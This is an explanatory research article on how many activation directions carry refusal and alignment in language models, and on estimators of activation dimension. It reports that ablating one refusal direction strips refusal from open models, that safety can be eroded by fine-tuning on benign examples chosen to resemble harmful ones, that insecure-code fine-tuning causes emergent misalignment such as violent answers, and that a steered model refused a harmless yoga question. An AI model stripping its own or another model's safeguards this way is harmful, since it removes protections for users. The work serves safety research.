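# How many directions in a language model's activations carry alignment, and what that means for repairing fine-tuning damage

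## What a direction is, and what "how many" can mean

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability that each possible token (a word or fragment of a word) comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text and then train it further to answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests. A model's alignment usually means the result of this further training. Customers and researchers often train the model again on their own data, to make it better at programming or turn it into a medical assistant, and this can damage its alignment even when nobody intends it.

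Some researchers look for fine-tuning damage in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Refusal and several kinds of misbehaviour seem to depend on a small part of these activations. It is hard to say how small, because researchers have counted at least five different things under similar names.

### Activations and directions

A language model computes a list of numbers for each token and revises it from layer to layer. The list at a given layer is the token's activation, and its length is the model's width. The width is 768 in GPT-2 small and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which appears in several experiments below.

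*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes how the list changes. It starts as a fixed vector for the token. Each layer then adds two contributions to it, one from attention, which draws on the earlier tokens, and one from a small network called an MLP, which uses the token's own vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. This vector is called the residual stream, and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared channel between the model's components. Because layers add to the stream, what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless something cancels it.

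An activation h of width 5,120 is a point in a space with 5,120 axes. A direction in that space is a vector v of length 1. The dot product h·v (the sum of the products of matching entries) gives h's component along v, which is how far h extends in that direction. A direction doesn't have to line up with a single axis, and the interesting ones generally combine many. A common way to find a direction is to average the activations on one set of inputs, such as harmful requests, and subtract the average on a contrasting set. Researchers call the result a difference-in-means direction.

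Ablation, or projecting out, removes the component along v:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Suppose an activation has two numbers instead of thousands, h = (4, 3), and the direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). Then h·v = 4.8, and subtracting 4.8v from h gives the ablated activation (1.12, −0.84), whose component along v is zero. The part of h at right angles to v doesn't change. Arditi and colleagues do this at every layer and every token so that later layers can't restore the component.

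Steering adds a multiple of the direction v to the activation h while the model runs, giving h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. When Arditi and colleagues added a refusal direction to the activations of Gemma 7B, a small Google model, it refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

A subspace consists of all linear combinations of a set of directions, and its rank is the number of independent directions in it. Ablating a subspace means subtracting an activation's component along each of a set of perpendicular directions that span it.

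### Fine-tuning and the damage it does

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model's weights, which are numbers stored in large matrices that determine what each layer adds to the activations for a given input. A matrix's weight update, ΔW, is its value after fine-tuning minus its value before. Many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original matrix unchanged and learns the update as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. If B has r columns, the update has rank at most r, so for any input it can add only combinations of r directions to that matrix's output. For a square matrix of width 5,120 and r = 32, LoRA trains 327,680 numbers instead of about 26 million. The number of directions in which the activations shift can't be inferred from the rank of the update, because each layer has several adapted matrices and their effects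 accumulate across layers.

The simpler kind of damage is loss of refusal. Suppose a chat model refuses to write a defamatory article about a politician. Its owner then fine-tunes it on school mathematics, and afterwards it writes the article. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) describes how this can happen in a commercial service. The provider trains the model to refuse, then lets customers upload files for a light second round of training, usually with LoRA. Repeating the safety training each time would cost too much, so the provider assumes that refusal survives, but it may not. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than openly harmful data did. The choice of harmless examples also matters. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), earlier work degraded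 safety with benign examples chosen because they resemble harmful ones in the activations or weight changes they produce.

Emergent misalignment is stranger, because fine-tuning on a narrow task changes how the model behaves elsewhere. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and gave no warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model. Schreiber and Goldstein asked it to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After fine-tuning on secure code it wrote "end the friendship", but after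 fine-tuning on insecure code its answer began "track them down and confront them with a gun".

Betley and colleagues ran two controls. Training on secure code written for the same requests produced no broad misalignment. Neither did training on an "educational" dataset, in which the assistant gave the same insecure code but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the educational data write insecure code about as often as models trained on the original insecure-code data, so they do learn the narrow skill. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational request explains the insecure code, so there is no need to assume that the assistant is malicious.

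This control is less clean than it first looked. After training GPT-4.1 on the educational version of the insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues found near-zero misalignment on ordinary questions, but 7.1% when they added context about preparing class materials. GPT-4o showed only 0.3% with the same context. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and could not tell the two datasets apart by the model's answers. The share of misaligned answers was 1.8 to 5.2% after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

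The size of the effect also varies considerably. The original rate was 20% on eight questions the experimenters selected and 6% on 48 they fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein replicated the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They count a model as emergently misaligned only if it does significantly worse than the same model fine-tuned on secure code, to distinguish emergent misalignment from the ordinary safety loss that any narrow fine-tuning can cause.

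### Five things to count

The width is the easiest number to get, and it only sets a ceiling.

"How many" can also mean the dimension of a cloud of activations, which is the number of directions that account for most of the spread in activations collected at one layer over many inputs. The usual tool is principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it, and so on. The number depends on which activations are in the cloud. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) computed a model's average activation for each of several hundred roles and found that 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variance among those averages. The same components explained only 19 to 34% of the variance in activations from ordinary conversations.

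The dimension of the shift that training causes is a separate quantity, measured by comparing activations on the same inputs before and after training. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) found that about 12 components held 95% of the variance in this shift in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has a width of 4,096.

Another possible count is the number of causal directions, those whose ablation or steering changes the behaviour. This can differ from the number of dimensions that explain most of the variance, and the two can count entirely different directions. Suppose activations vary around zero along three axes with variances 100, 25 and 1, and the model refuses exactly when the third coordinate is positive. The first two principal components hold 125 of the total variance of 126, or 99%. An analyst who keeps the components that explain 99% of the variance therefore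 reports two dimensions and discards the only one that affects refusal. Ablating the third direction removes less than 1% of the variance but stops the model from ever refusing, while ablating the first two removes the rest and changes no answer.

If fine-tuning moves every activation by (5, 0, −2), the shift has one dimension, and 86% of its squared length lies along the first axis, where it has no effect. The rest lowers the third coordinate by two standard deviations. If that coordinate follows a bell curve, refusals drop from half of all inputs to about 2%. Adding 2 back along the third axis restores them without undoing the larger part of the shift. The width here is three, the cloud has about two dimensions, and the shift and the causal count are both one, but the shift's direction differs from the causal direction.

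In a real model, the directions of greatest variance can have little effect on the output. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) found that two directions carry 90% of the variance in the final layer of GPT-2 small. Removing the variation along them did not worsen the model's predictions on a sample passage. Keeping only the 32 directions of greatest variance, which hold 99% of it, raised the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among) from 29 to 269. When Quemy steered the model with pushes of equal size, pushes along the eight directions of greatest variance changed the output about a fifth as much as pushes along random directions.

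The mismatch is largely absent in the other families Quemy tested, Pythia and Qwen, where variance in the final layer is spread widely and the high-variance directions roughly coincide with the useful ones. In all six models, predicting the next token to within 5% of normal perplexity took 70 to 90% of the width. Narrower tasks took far fewer dimensions. About six coordinates in a middle layer of GPT-2 were enough to read off how uncertain the model was about the next token. A behaviour could therefore have few dimensions even in a model that uses most of its width for everything else.

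The fifth quantity is the number of independent ways in which behaviour varies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured how fine-tuning shifted eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. The shifts had an effective dimension of 1.63, where a value near eight would have meant that the behaviours moved largely independently. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on 37 alignment behaviours and found that one common factor explained 60% of the variation, though 24 models is a small sample for so many behaviours. Both figures come from scores of the models' answers, so they are weak evidence of how many directions there are. If three separate directions each raised the same group of bad behaviours, the behaviour would still look one-dimensional.

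### Removing, producing, finding

"The number of causal directions" can mean how many directions an experimenter must remove before the behaviour disappears, how many are enough to produce it, or how many distinct ones the experimenter can find.

Suppose a model refuses whenever any one of three coordinates is high. Raising one coordinate causes a refusal, but stopping refusals requires ablating all three. If the model instead refuses only when all three are high, ablating one is enough to stop refusals, but causing a refusal requires raising all three. An experiment that only steers and one that only ablates can therefore give different but correct counts for the same model.

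The number of distinct directions that produce a behaviour is an even looser measure. In the three-axis example, steering along (0.6, 0, 0.8) also raises the third coordinate, so a strong enough push produces refusal. The same is true of any other direction with a positive third component, and there are infinitely many. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in two real models and across five traits, many geometrically distinct vectors had indistinguishable effects on behaviour.

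Ablation is more sensitive to errors in the direction. Removing (0.6, 0, 0.8) turns the third coordinate into 0.36 times itself minus 0.48 times the first. Because the first coordinate varies ten times as widely as the third, refusal remains but now depends mostly on the first coordinate, which is unrelated to it.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They extracted eleven refusal directions from eleven kinds of request, such as hate speech, requests for professional advice and questions too incomplete to answer. Most pairs of directions were far from parallel. Any one of them was enough to induce refusal in Gemma-2-9B. Steering along it raised refusal of harmful requests to between 92 and 100%, and refusal of harmless ones nearly as high. Ablating the directions one at a time removed only 0 to 14% of the model's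 refusals. But ablating a single direction computed from a mixture of all eleven sources removed 81%, so one direction can be nearly enough for ablation too, if it is the right one.

The count also varies by model. Arditi and colleagues found that one direction was sufficient for refusal in each of 13 chat models, whereas *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found no direction in GPT-OSS-20B that could be ablated to remove refusal while keeping the model's text coherent. Even where one direction works, a search may find more. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found several independent directions, though those found later had weaker effects.

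### What a small count would mean for repair

*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) explains why fine-tuning damage would be easier to repair if it were confined to a few directions. One could monitor those directions during training, or ablate them afterwards, without retraining the whole model. If the damage were spread over much of the activation space, undoing it would risk disrupting everything else the model does. Gulati and Raval report that about ten components hold 60 to 70% of the variance in a misaligned model's activations. But they computed those components from the fine-tuned model's activations on misaligned responses, without subtracting the original model's activations. The figure therefore describes how concentrated the activations themselves are, and they can be concentrated in a few directions for reasons unrelated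 to harm.

Nadaf's evidence is better suited to the question because it comes from intervention. Before any harmful training, he extracted a subspace of rank 4 from the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Projecting it out throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out a random subspace of the same rank had no effect. But removing the extracted subspace, even though it had only four dimensions, also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

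Having few directions is also a weakness, because if refusal rests on one direction, anyone who holds the weights can remove it. Arditi and colleagues nearly eliminated refusal in open models with a simple edit to the weights, without further training or examples of harmful answers. Fine-tuning may also do more accidental damage for the same reason. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned before training on insecure code tended to lose more alignment (a correlation of −0.60). They consider this consistent with alignment being concentrated along one direction, so that disturbing it has broad effects, but they acknowledge that better-aligned models may simply be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

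## Estimating the dimension of a set of activations

The dimension of a set of activations is relatively easy to estimate, because it only requires running the model on a set of texts and recording the activations. The estimate doesn't show which directions control behaviour, but it provides a baseline for judging whether refusal uses few directions compared with the activations in general. Estimates depend heavily on the method, ranging from about 2 dimensions to more than 500 for GPT-2 small.

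### Choosing the activations

The choice of texts can reverse which set of activations has the higher dimension. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared the activations of Qwen3-8B on nouns and on prepositions. In ordinary text, the noun activations had the higher dimension at nearly every layer, but the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample only about 43. When the samples each had 25 words, with 400 occurrences of each word, the preposition activations had the higher dimension. A comparison between harmful and harmless requests could go wrong in the same way if one set came from a handful of templates and the other from real conversations.

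Most researchers keep only the last token's activation from each text. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* that attention draws only on earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can hold information about the whole text, and that the model predicts the next token from it. Keeping every token gives a larger sample, but activations from one text resemble each other. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found that the similarity between different prompts hardly changed from layer to layer. They contrast this with earlier work in which tokens of the same prompt grew more similar across the layers of a Llama model.

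The estimate also depends on the layer and on where within the layer the activations are taken. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, measured the residual stream and the output that each MLP adds to it. The dimension rose and fell sharply across layers in the MLP outputs and much more gradually in the residual stream.

### Subtracting the mean

The next step is usually to subtract the average activation, so that the estimate reflects how activations differ from one another rather than how far they all lie from zero. Suppose activations vary along ten perpendicular directions, with variances of 50, 20, 10, 5, 5 and 2 for each of the remaining five, for a total of 100. Their average is a vector of length 20 perpendicular to all ten. Without the subtraction, the average acts as an eleventh direction with a value of 400, four times the total of the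 other ten. This lowers the participation ratio, an estimator defined below, from 3.3 to 1.5.

Some real models have a mean activation as large as the one in the example, where two activations typically have a cosine similarity (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths) of about 0.8. Schulte and Rügamer measured about the same similarity between prompts in Pythia-6.9B, but only about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Comparing these models without subtracting the mean would largely amount to comparing the sizes of their means.

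Subtracting the mean is a mistake when the mean is the effect under study. If fine-tuning moves every activation by the same vector, the mean difference is that vector, and subtracting it reduces every difference to zero.

### Four ways to summarise a spectrum

The n centred activations form the rows of a matrix with one column per coordinate. If its singular values are s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, the variance along the i-th principal component is λᵢ = sᵢ²/(n − 1). These variances form the spectrum. Linear estimators reduce the spectrum to one number in different ways, and they give quite different answers for the ten variances above.

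| Estimator | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variance threshold (95%) | smallest m for which λ₁ + … + λₘ reaches 95% of the total | 8 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλⱼ | 4.9 |
| Participation ratio | (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² | 3.3 |
| Stable rank | Σλᵢ / λ₁ | 2 |

The first seven components hold 94% of the variance and the eighth brings the total to 96%, so the threshold count is 8. The variance shares (0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and so on) have an entropy of 1.59, so the effective rank is e^1.59, or 4.9. The participation ratio is 100² divided by the sum of the squared variances, 3,070, which gives about 3.3. The stable rank is the total variance, 100, divided by the largest variance, 50, which gives 2.

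If D of the variances are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank, the participation ratio and the stable rank all equal D. When the nonzero variances are unequal, the three measures differ because they give different weight to small variances. The stable rank depends only on the total and the largest variance. The participation ratio squares the variances, so small ones add little to its denominator. The effective rank uses the entropy, which gives small variances somewhat more influence. The stable rank is never larger than the participation ratio, which is never larger than the effective rank.

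The participation ratio is popular in both neuroscience and machine learning. When it is about 3, the top three components typically explain 70 to 80% of the variance, according to earlier work cited in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025). In the example, the top three components explain 80%. Adding a direction with tiny variance hardly changes the ratio but raises the ordinary rank by 1.

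A variance threshold is easy to explain but arbitrary. The same ten variances give 2 components at 70%, 5 at 90%, 8 at 95% and 10 at 99%. *The Assistant Axis* counted role components at 70%, but the count for the alignment shift in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used 95%, so the two counts are not comparable.

The term "effective rank" is ambiguous too. The original definition, as Schulte and Rügamer describe it, uses shares of the singular values instead of their squares. For the example spectrum, that version gives 8.3 instead of 4.9.

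### How many inputs are enough

A sample of n centred activations spans at most n − 1 directions, so an estimate from 200 prompts cannot exceed 199 dimensions. Estimates are too low even well below that limit.

Chun and colleagues explain why this happens to the participation ratio. Its denominator is proportional to the average squared dot product over all pairs of activations. Those pairs include each activation paired with itself, which gives a large value however many dimensions the cloud has. Self-pairs make up 1/n of the total, so in a small sample they inflate the denominator and lower the estimate. If the activations have similar lengths and the sample isn't tiny, the result is approximately

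1/estimate ≈ 1/n + 1/true value

The full formula has another term for neurons the experimenter did not record. The term matters for brain recordings but not for language models, where one can read every coordinate. If the true dimension is 100, the estimate is about 67 with 200 inputs and about 95 with 2,000. Comparing 200 harmful prompts with 2,000 harmless ones could therefore show a difference in dimension where none exists.

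Chun and colleagues propose a correction that computes the averages only over distinct inputs. On artificial data with 50 true dimensions, it recovered the right value across a wide range of sample sizes. They also applied it to Llama 3, using the last tokens of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimate was far too low but still showed the general pattern across layers. A small sample can therefore be enough to compare layers, even when the estimates are wrong. Without the correction, one can check whether the estimate levels off as more inputs are added.

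### Dimension from distances between neighbours

Linear estimators count straight directions. If the activations lie on a curved surface, fewer coordinates may be enough to locate a point on it. The number of coordinates needed is the intrinsic dimension. Researchers estimate it from how quickly a point's number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number on a line, quadruples it on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by 2ᵈ in d dimensions.

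The two-nearest-neighbour estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each activation to its first and second neighbours. Let μ = r₂/r₁, and assume that the points have roughly constant density out to the second neighbour. Once r₂ is fixed, the first neighbour is equally likely to lie anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The ratio μ exceeds some number x exactly when the first neighbour lies within r₂/x of the centre. The probability of this is the volume of the smaller ball divided by that of the larger:

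P(μ > x) = x⁻ᵈ

In two dimensions the median ratio is 1.41. In twenty it is 1.035, since almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface. The formula also implies that ln μ has an average of 1/d, so n activations give the estimate

d ≈ n / Σ ln μᵢ

Suppose five activations have ratios of 1.02, 1.05, 1.08, 1.15 and 1.30. The natural logarithms of these ratios add up to 0.548, so the estimated dimension is 5/0.548, or about 9.1. A real estimate needs many more points, with duplicates removed first because two identical activations have r₁ = 0 and an infinite ratio.

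The maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE), which Levina and Bickel introduced in 2004, uses k neighbours instead of two. If Tᵢ is the distance from an activation to its i-th neighbour, the estimate at that activation is

d ≈ [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ ln(Tₖ/Tᵢ) ]⁻¹

where i runs from 1 to k − 1. With four neighbours at distances 1.00, 1.05, 1.08 and 1.10, the three logarithms average 0.0534 and the estimate is 18.7. Researchers then average over all activations, often by averaging the inverse estimates and inverting the result. With k = 2 this gives TwoNN. More neighbours make the estimate steadier, but the density must then be constant over a larger region.

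The generalized-ratio estimator, GRIDE, compares the distance to the k-th neighbour with the distance to the 2k-th. Between the two, the number of neighbours doubles. If the distance grows by a factor μ, then μᵈ ≈ 2, and d is roughly ln 2/ln μ. A ratio of 1.035 therefore suggests about 20 dimensions. The actual estimator uses the exact distribution of the ratio,

f(μ) = d(μᵈ − 1)ᵏ⁻¹ / (B(k,k) μ^(d(2k−1)+1))

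where B(k,k), a value of the beta function, makes the probabilities add up to one. A computer searches for the d that makes the observed ratios most likely. Setting k = 1 gives TwoNN again, and raising k measures the cloud at a larger scale. Cheng and colleagues try many values of k and choose one in a range where the estimate barely changes.

### What the estimates show in language models

Neighbour-based estimates for language models are usually in the tens or lower. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, measured six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with widths from 768 to 2,048. The TwoNN estimate peaked between 19.2 and 22.1 in every model, which is 1 to 3% of the width, and the MLE estimate peaked between 23 and 30. Some of this close agreement across models could come from the method, because Mabrok had only about 1,800 activations per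 layer and both estimators increasingly underestimate the true dimension as it rises.

Joshi and colleagues studied 28 models on multiple-choice questions and simple reasoning tasks. They estimated the dimension of the activations with TwoNN, MLE and GRIDE, and got estimates mostly between 5 and 37 in models with widths from 768 to 4,096.

In most of these models the estimate rises in the early layers, peaks, and falls towards the output. Cheng and colleagues examined five models with 32 layers each. In four of them the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT-6.7B it ran from about layer 17 to 23. The peak shrank considerably when they shuffled the order of the tokens, and untrained models had no peak. They conclude that these layers build an abstract representation of the text. These results show that the peak depends on something the model has learned,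 but they don't establish that the number of dimensions is what matters.

To see whether the peak was related to the model's answers, Joshi and colleagues converted the residual stream at each layer directly into token probabilities and checked where the correct answer emerged. On several tasks accuracy jumped just after the peak, though they describe the link as only a correlation. The estimate at the last layer was a poor guide to which models answered well, and among models that beat the baseline it no longer correlated with accuracy.

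Fine-tuning has no consistent effect on intrinsic dimension, so a change in dimension is not a usable warning that fine-tuning has damaged a model. In *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, Janapati and Ji (2024) used LoRA to fine-tune four models on eight language tasks, with 1,000 examples per task, then computed TwoNN on 5,000 other prompts. The fine-tuned models were more accurate than the same models given worked examples in the prompt, and they generally had a lower dimension. But this comparison doesn't show that training lowers the dimension. During longer training of two of the models, the estimate sometimes fell at first and then generally rose. Janapati and Ji also report that Doimo and colleagues, working on exam questions, had found a higher dimension after fine-tuning than with examples in the prompt.

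### How 19 and 538 can both be right

Mabrok's TwoNN estimate for GPT-2 small peaks at 19, but Quemy found that next-token prediction needs 70 to 90% of the width, which is at least 538 directions in this model. The second figure is based on the model's performance rather than its variance, but like a variance-based figure, it is a count of straight directions. Curvature can make such a count far larger than the intrinsic dimension.

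The points with 200 coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, and so on up to cos 100t and sin 100t form a closed curve as t varies, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. But the curve spans all 200 directions, and if t is uniform over a full cycle, the variance is the same in each, so the participation ratio, the effective rank and the stable rank are all 200. A neuroscience review, *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021), distinguishes this linear dimension from the intrinsic dimension by calling it the embedding dimension.

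The linear count matters more for ablation, because ablation projects out a linear subspace. Erasing all the variation along this curve would require removing 200 directions, even though one number is enough to specify a position on it. An intrinsic dimension of 20 in a language model's activations therefore doesn't mean that acting on 20 directions would be enough to control the model.

### Errors that repeated measurement can reveal

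A linear estimate can also be far too small. Quemy found that two directions dominate the variance in GPT-2 small's final layer. The participation ratio there therefore can't exceed about 2.5, whatever the rest of the spectrum looks like. Mabrok's MLE estimate for the same layer, on different text, was 11.

A few coordinates with huge values can produce this kind of spectrum. To check for them, one can remove the coordinates with the largest variances and recompute the estimate. If it rises sharply, the original estimate mostly described those coordinates. One can also rescale every coordinate to the same variance, but then coordinates that barely vary count as much as the others. Rescaling also changes the distances between activations, and therefore the neighbour-based estimates. It makes sense to report results with and without such a correction.

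Noise affects neighbour-based estimates most at short distances. A thin wire looks one-dimensional from afar, but points inside it that are closer together than its thickness fill three dimensions. When Chun and colleagues generated noisy data of known local dimension, TwoNN greatly overestimated it. A local version of their corrected participation ratio, which uses only points within a chosen radius, came close to the true value. They needed two noisy measurements of each point to separate the noise from the signal.

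Curvature causes errors at long distances. On a circle, close neighbours give the correct dimension of 1. But half the points lie within a straight-line distance of 1.41 radii from any given point, and all of them lie within 2 radii. The number of neighbours therefore doubles while the distance grows by a factor of 1.41, which gives a dimension of 2. Computing GRIDE at many scales helps detect both problems. An estimate that drops as k increases from very small values suggests noise, and one that starts to drift again at large k may reflect curvature.

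A dimension estimate can be stable and still measure the wrong thing. Osman and colleagues built sets of 10,000 activations that used between 1 and 10,000 different nouns. With 100 nouns, each activation has 99 others that end in the same word. If GRIDE compares the distances to an activation's 32nd and 64th nearest neighbours, both neighbours usually belong to the same noun, so the estimate describes how one word's activation varies with context. If it uses the 128th and 256th, both must belong to other nouns, and the estimate describes the space of nouns. Using more distinct nouns lowered the estimate at the smaller scale and raised it at the larger one.

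This probably explains the reversal between nouns and prepositions. In the first comparison, each preposition appeared more than 200 times on average and each noun about four times. Osman and colleagues compared the 64th and 128th neighbours, so they measured variation within single words for prepositions and across different words for nouns. With 400 occurrences of every word, both estimates measured variation within words. Prompts that share a template may cluster similarly, and an estimate with a small k would then measure variation within the template.

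High dimension itself causes the error that is hardest to fix. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points evenly from balls of known dimension. TwoNN and MLE both underestimated the dimension, and by much more as the true dimension rose. In 5 dimensions, the nearest of 5,000 points to the centre of a ball typically lies at 18% of the radius. In 50 dimensions, it lies at 84%. For most points, a neighbourhood that wide extends beyond the edge of the cloud, where there are no points. The number of neighbours then grows too slowly with distance, so the estimate comes out low. Getting neighbours as close in 50 dimensions as 5,000 points provide in 5 would take about 10³⁷ points.

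### Do these methods measure intrinsic dimension at all?

Researchers often treat neighbour-based estimates as lower bounds for this reason. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the error is inconsistent, which would make the estimates unreliable even for comparing which layers have more dimensions.

They define the dimension at a point by how quickly the probability of finding an activation within a ball of radius r around it shrinks as r approaches zero. In d dimensions, the probability shrinks like rᵈ. Most neural network layers are Lipschitz, meaning they can't increase the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor L. (Attention meets this condition only if its inputs are bounded.) Such a layer sends everything within r of a point to within Lr of the point's image. The ball of radius Lr around the image therefore holds at least as much probability as the original ball, and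 the constant L doesn't affect the exponent as r approaches zero. The true intrinsic dimension can therefore fall from one layer to the next but should never rise, yet the estimates regularly rise in the early layers.

For language models, Schulte and Rügamer reach the even stronger conclusion that the activations at every layer have an intrinsic dimension of zero. There are only countably many finite texts, so each layer has only countably many possible activations. A countable set has dimension zero under the strict definition, so an estimate of 20 is wrong at every layer.

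The argument about rising estimates is weaker for language models than for image networks. Studies of language models usually track the last token, but its activation at one layer doesn't determine its activation at the next, because attention also brings in information from earlier tokens. So the dimension of the last token's activations could rise even if the dimension of all the tokens' activations taken together did not.

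The strict definition also concerns distances approaching zero, whereas the estimators work at the distances between actual samples. A strip one metre long and a millimetre wide looks one-dimensional when the samples are a centimetre apart. If a layer stretches the strip's width to a metre, it looks two-dimensional, although it always had two dimensions. The estimates can still usefully describe the cloud at a stated scale, but they aren't the number of coordinates the model uses.

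Schulte and Rügamer find that in the early layers of Llama, Mistral and Pythia, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which raises the dimension estimate. For example, if the k-th and 2k-th neighbours lie at distances 10 and 12 and both distances increase by 30, their ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.05 and the estimate rises from about 4 to 14. The entropy of the spectrum (the logarithm of the effective rank in the table above) rises and falls across layers in much the same way as the GRIDE estimate. Neither the width, which is the same at every layer, nor the cosine similarity between prompts accounts for this pattern. Schulte and Rügamer therefore interpret it as a change in how evenly the variance is distributed over linear directions, and recommend reporting entropy alongside intrinsic dimension. This is a reason to start with the spectrum when planning to ablate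 or steer along linear directions.

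## Measuring what training changed inside a model

A dimension estimate for a single model's activations can't separate what the model learned in its original training from what it learned later. To isolate the effect of the later training, researchers run the versions from before and after it on the same inputs, subtract one set of activations from the other, and count the directions in which the activations moved. The count depends on choices that are easy to overlook; for one model, subtracting the average difference raises the count from 12 to 78.

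### The matrix of differences

The method starts with n inputs, one layer and one token position, such as the last token of each prompt. Each input gives one activation from each version of the model, and the differences become the columns of a matrix:

M = [h_after(x₁) − h_before(x₁), …, h_after(xₙ) − h_before(xₙ)]

The singular value decomposition of this matrix is M = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions in activation space, and each has a singular value σᵢ. The squared singular values add up to the total squared length of all the differences, so σᵢ² divided by that total is the share of the squared length that lies along direction i. This is principal component analysis without the usual first step of subtracting the mean.

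Subtracting one model's activations from another's only makes sense if each coordinate plays roughly the same role in both. That is plausible after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning starts from the existing weights. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and found that the cosine similarity between activations before and after training stayed at 0.96 or higher in the three layers examined. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 still differ by 28% of that length, which leaves plenty to measure.

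Some researchers keep only the average difference. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, describes averaging the differences over tokens and prompts and adding the result to the original model's activations. An average gives only one direction, so counting directions requires the whole matrix of differences.

### Separating training from formatting

Chat models receive each conversation in a template, with special markers around the user's and the assistant's turns. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, normally receives plain text. Comparing the two models in their usual formats therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of the template. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, by Yuki Nakamura, proposes a protocol to separate the two effects.

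Nakamura compared three base models with their chat versions, using 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless factual questions. Both models in each pair received every prompt with and without the template. Nakamura recorded the residual stream at the last token and computed four differences:

| Variant | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Naive | chat model with template − base model without it |
| Template-matched | chat model with template − base model with template |
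| Within-model | chat model with template − chat model without it |
| Difference-in-differences | template-matched difference on each harmful request − average template-matched difference on the harmless questions |

The naive difference equals the template-matched difference plus the template's effect on the base model, an effect unrelated to training.

For each variant, Nakamura counted the components needed to reach 95% of the total squared length, then averaged over the layers. Nakamura calls this count the effective rank, but it is a variance-threshold count rather than the entropy-based measure of the same name. Converted from shares of the width, the results on harmful requests are approximately:

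| Chat model | Naive | Template-matched | Within-model | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 46 | 12 | 54 | 41 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 34 | 17 | 60 | 43 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 34 | 16 | 40 | 59 |

The template inflates the count by a factor of 3.9 in Llama, 2.0 in Gemma and 2.2 in Qwen. The within-model column compares each model with itself, so training contributes nothing to the difference. Its count is still higher than the count for the naive difference in all three models, which shows how complicated the formatting effect is.

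The 12 to 17 components left after matching the template aren't all about safety, because the change from a base model to its chat version includes everything the model learned about answering questions. On the harmless questions, the template-matched counts were about 24, 34 and 18, somewhat higher than on harmful requests but still tiny compared with the width. Nakamura also found low counts for ordinary concepts, so a low count isn't enough to identify a safety mechanism.

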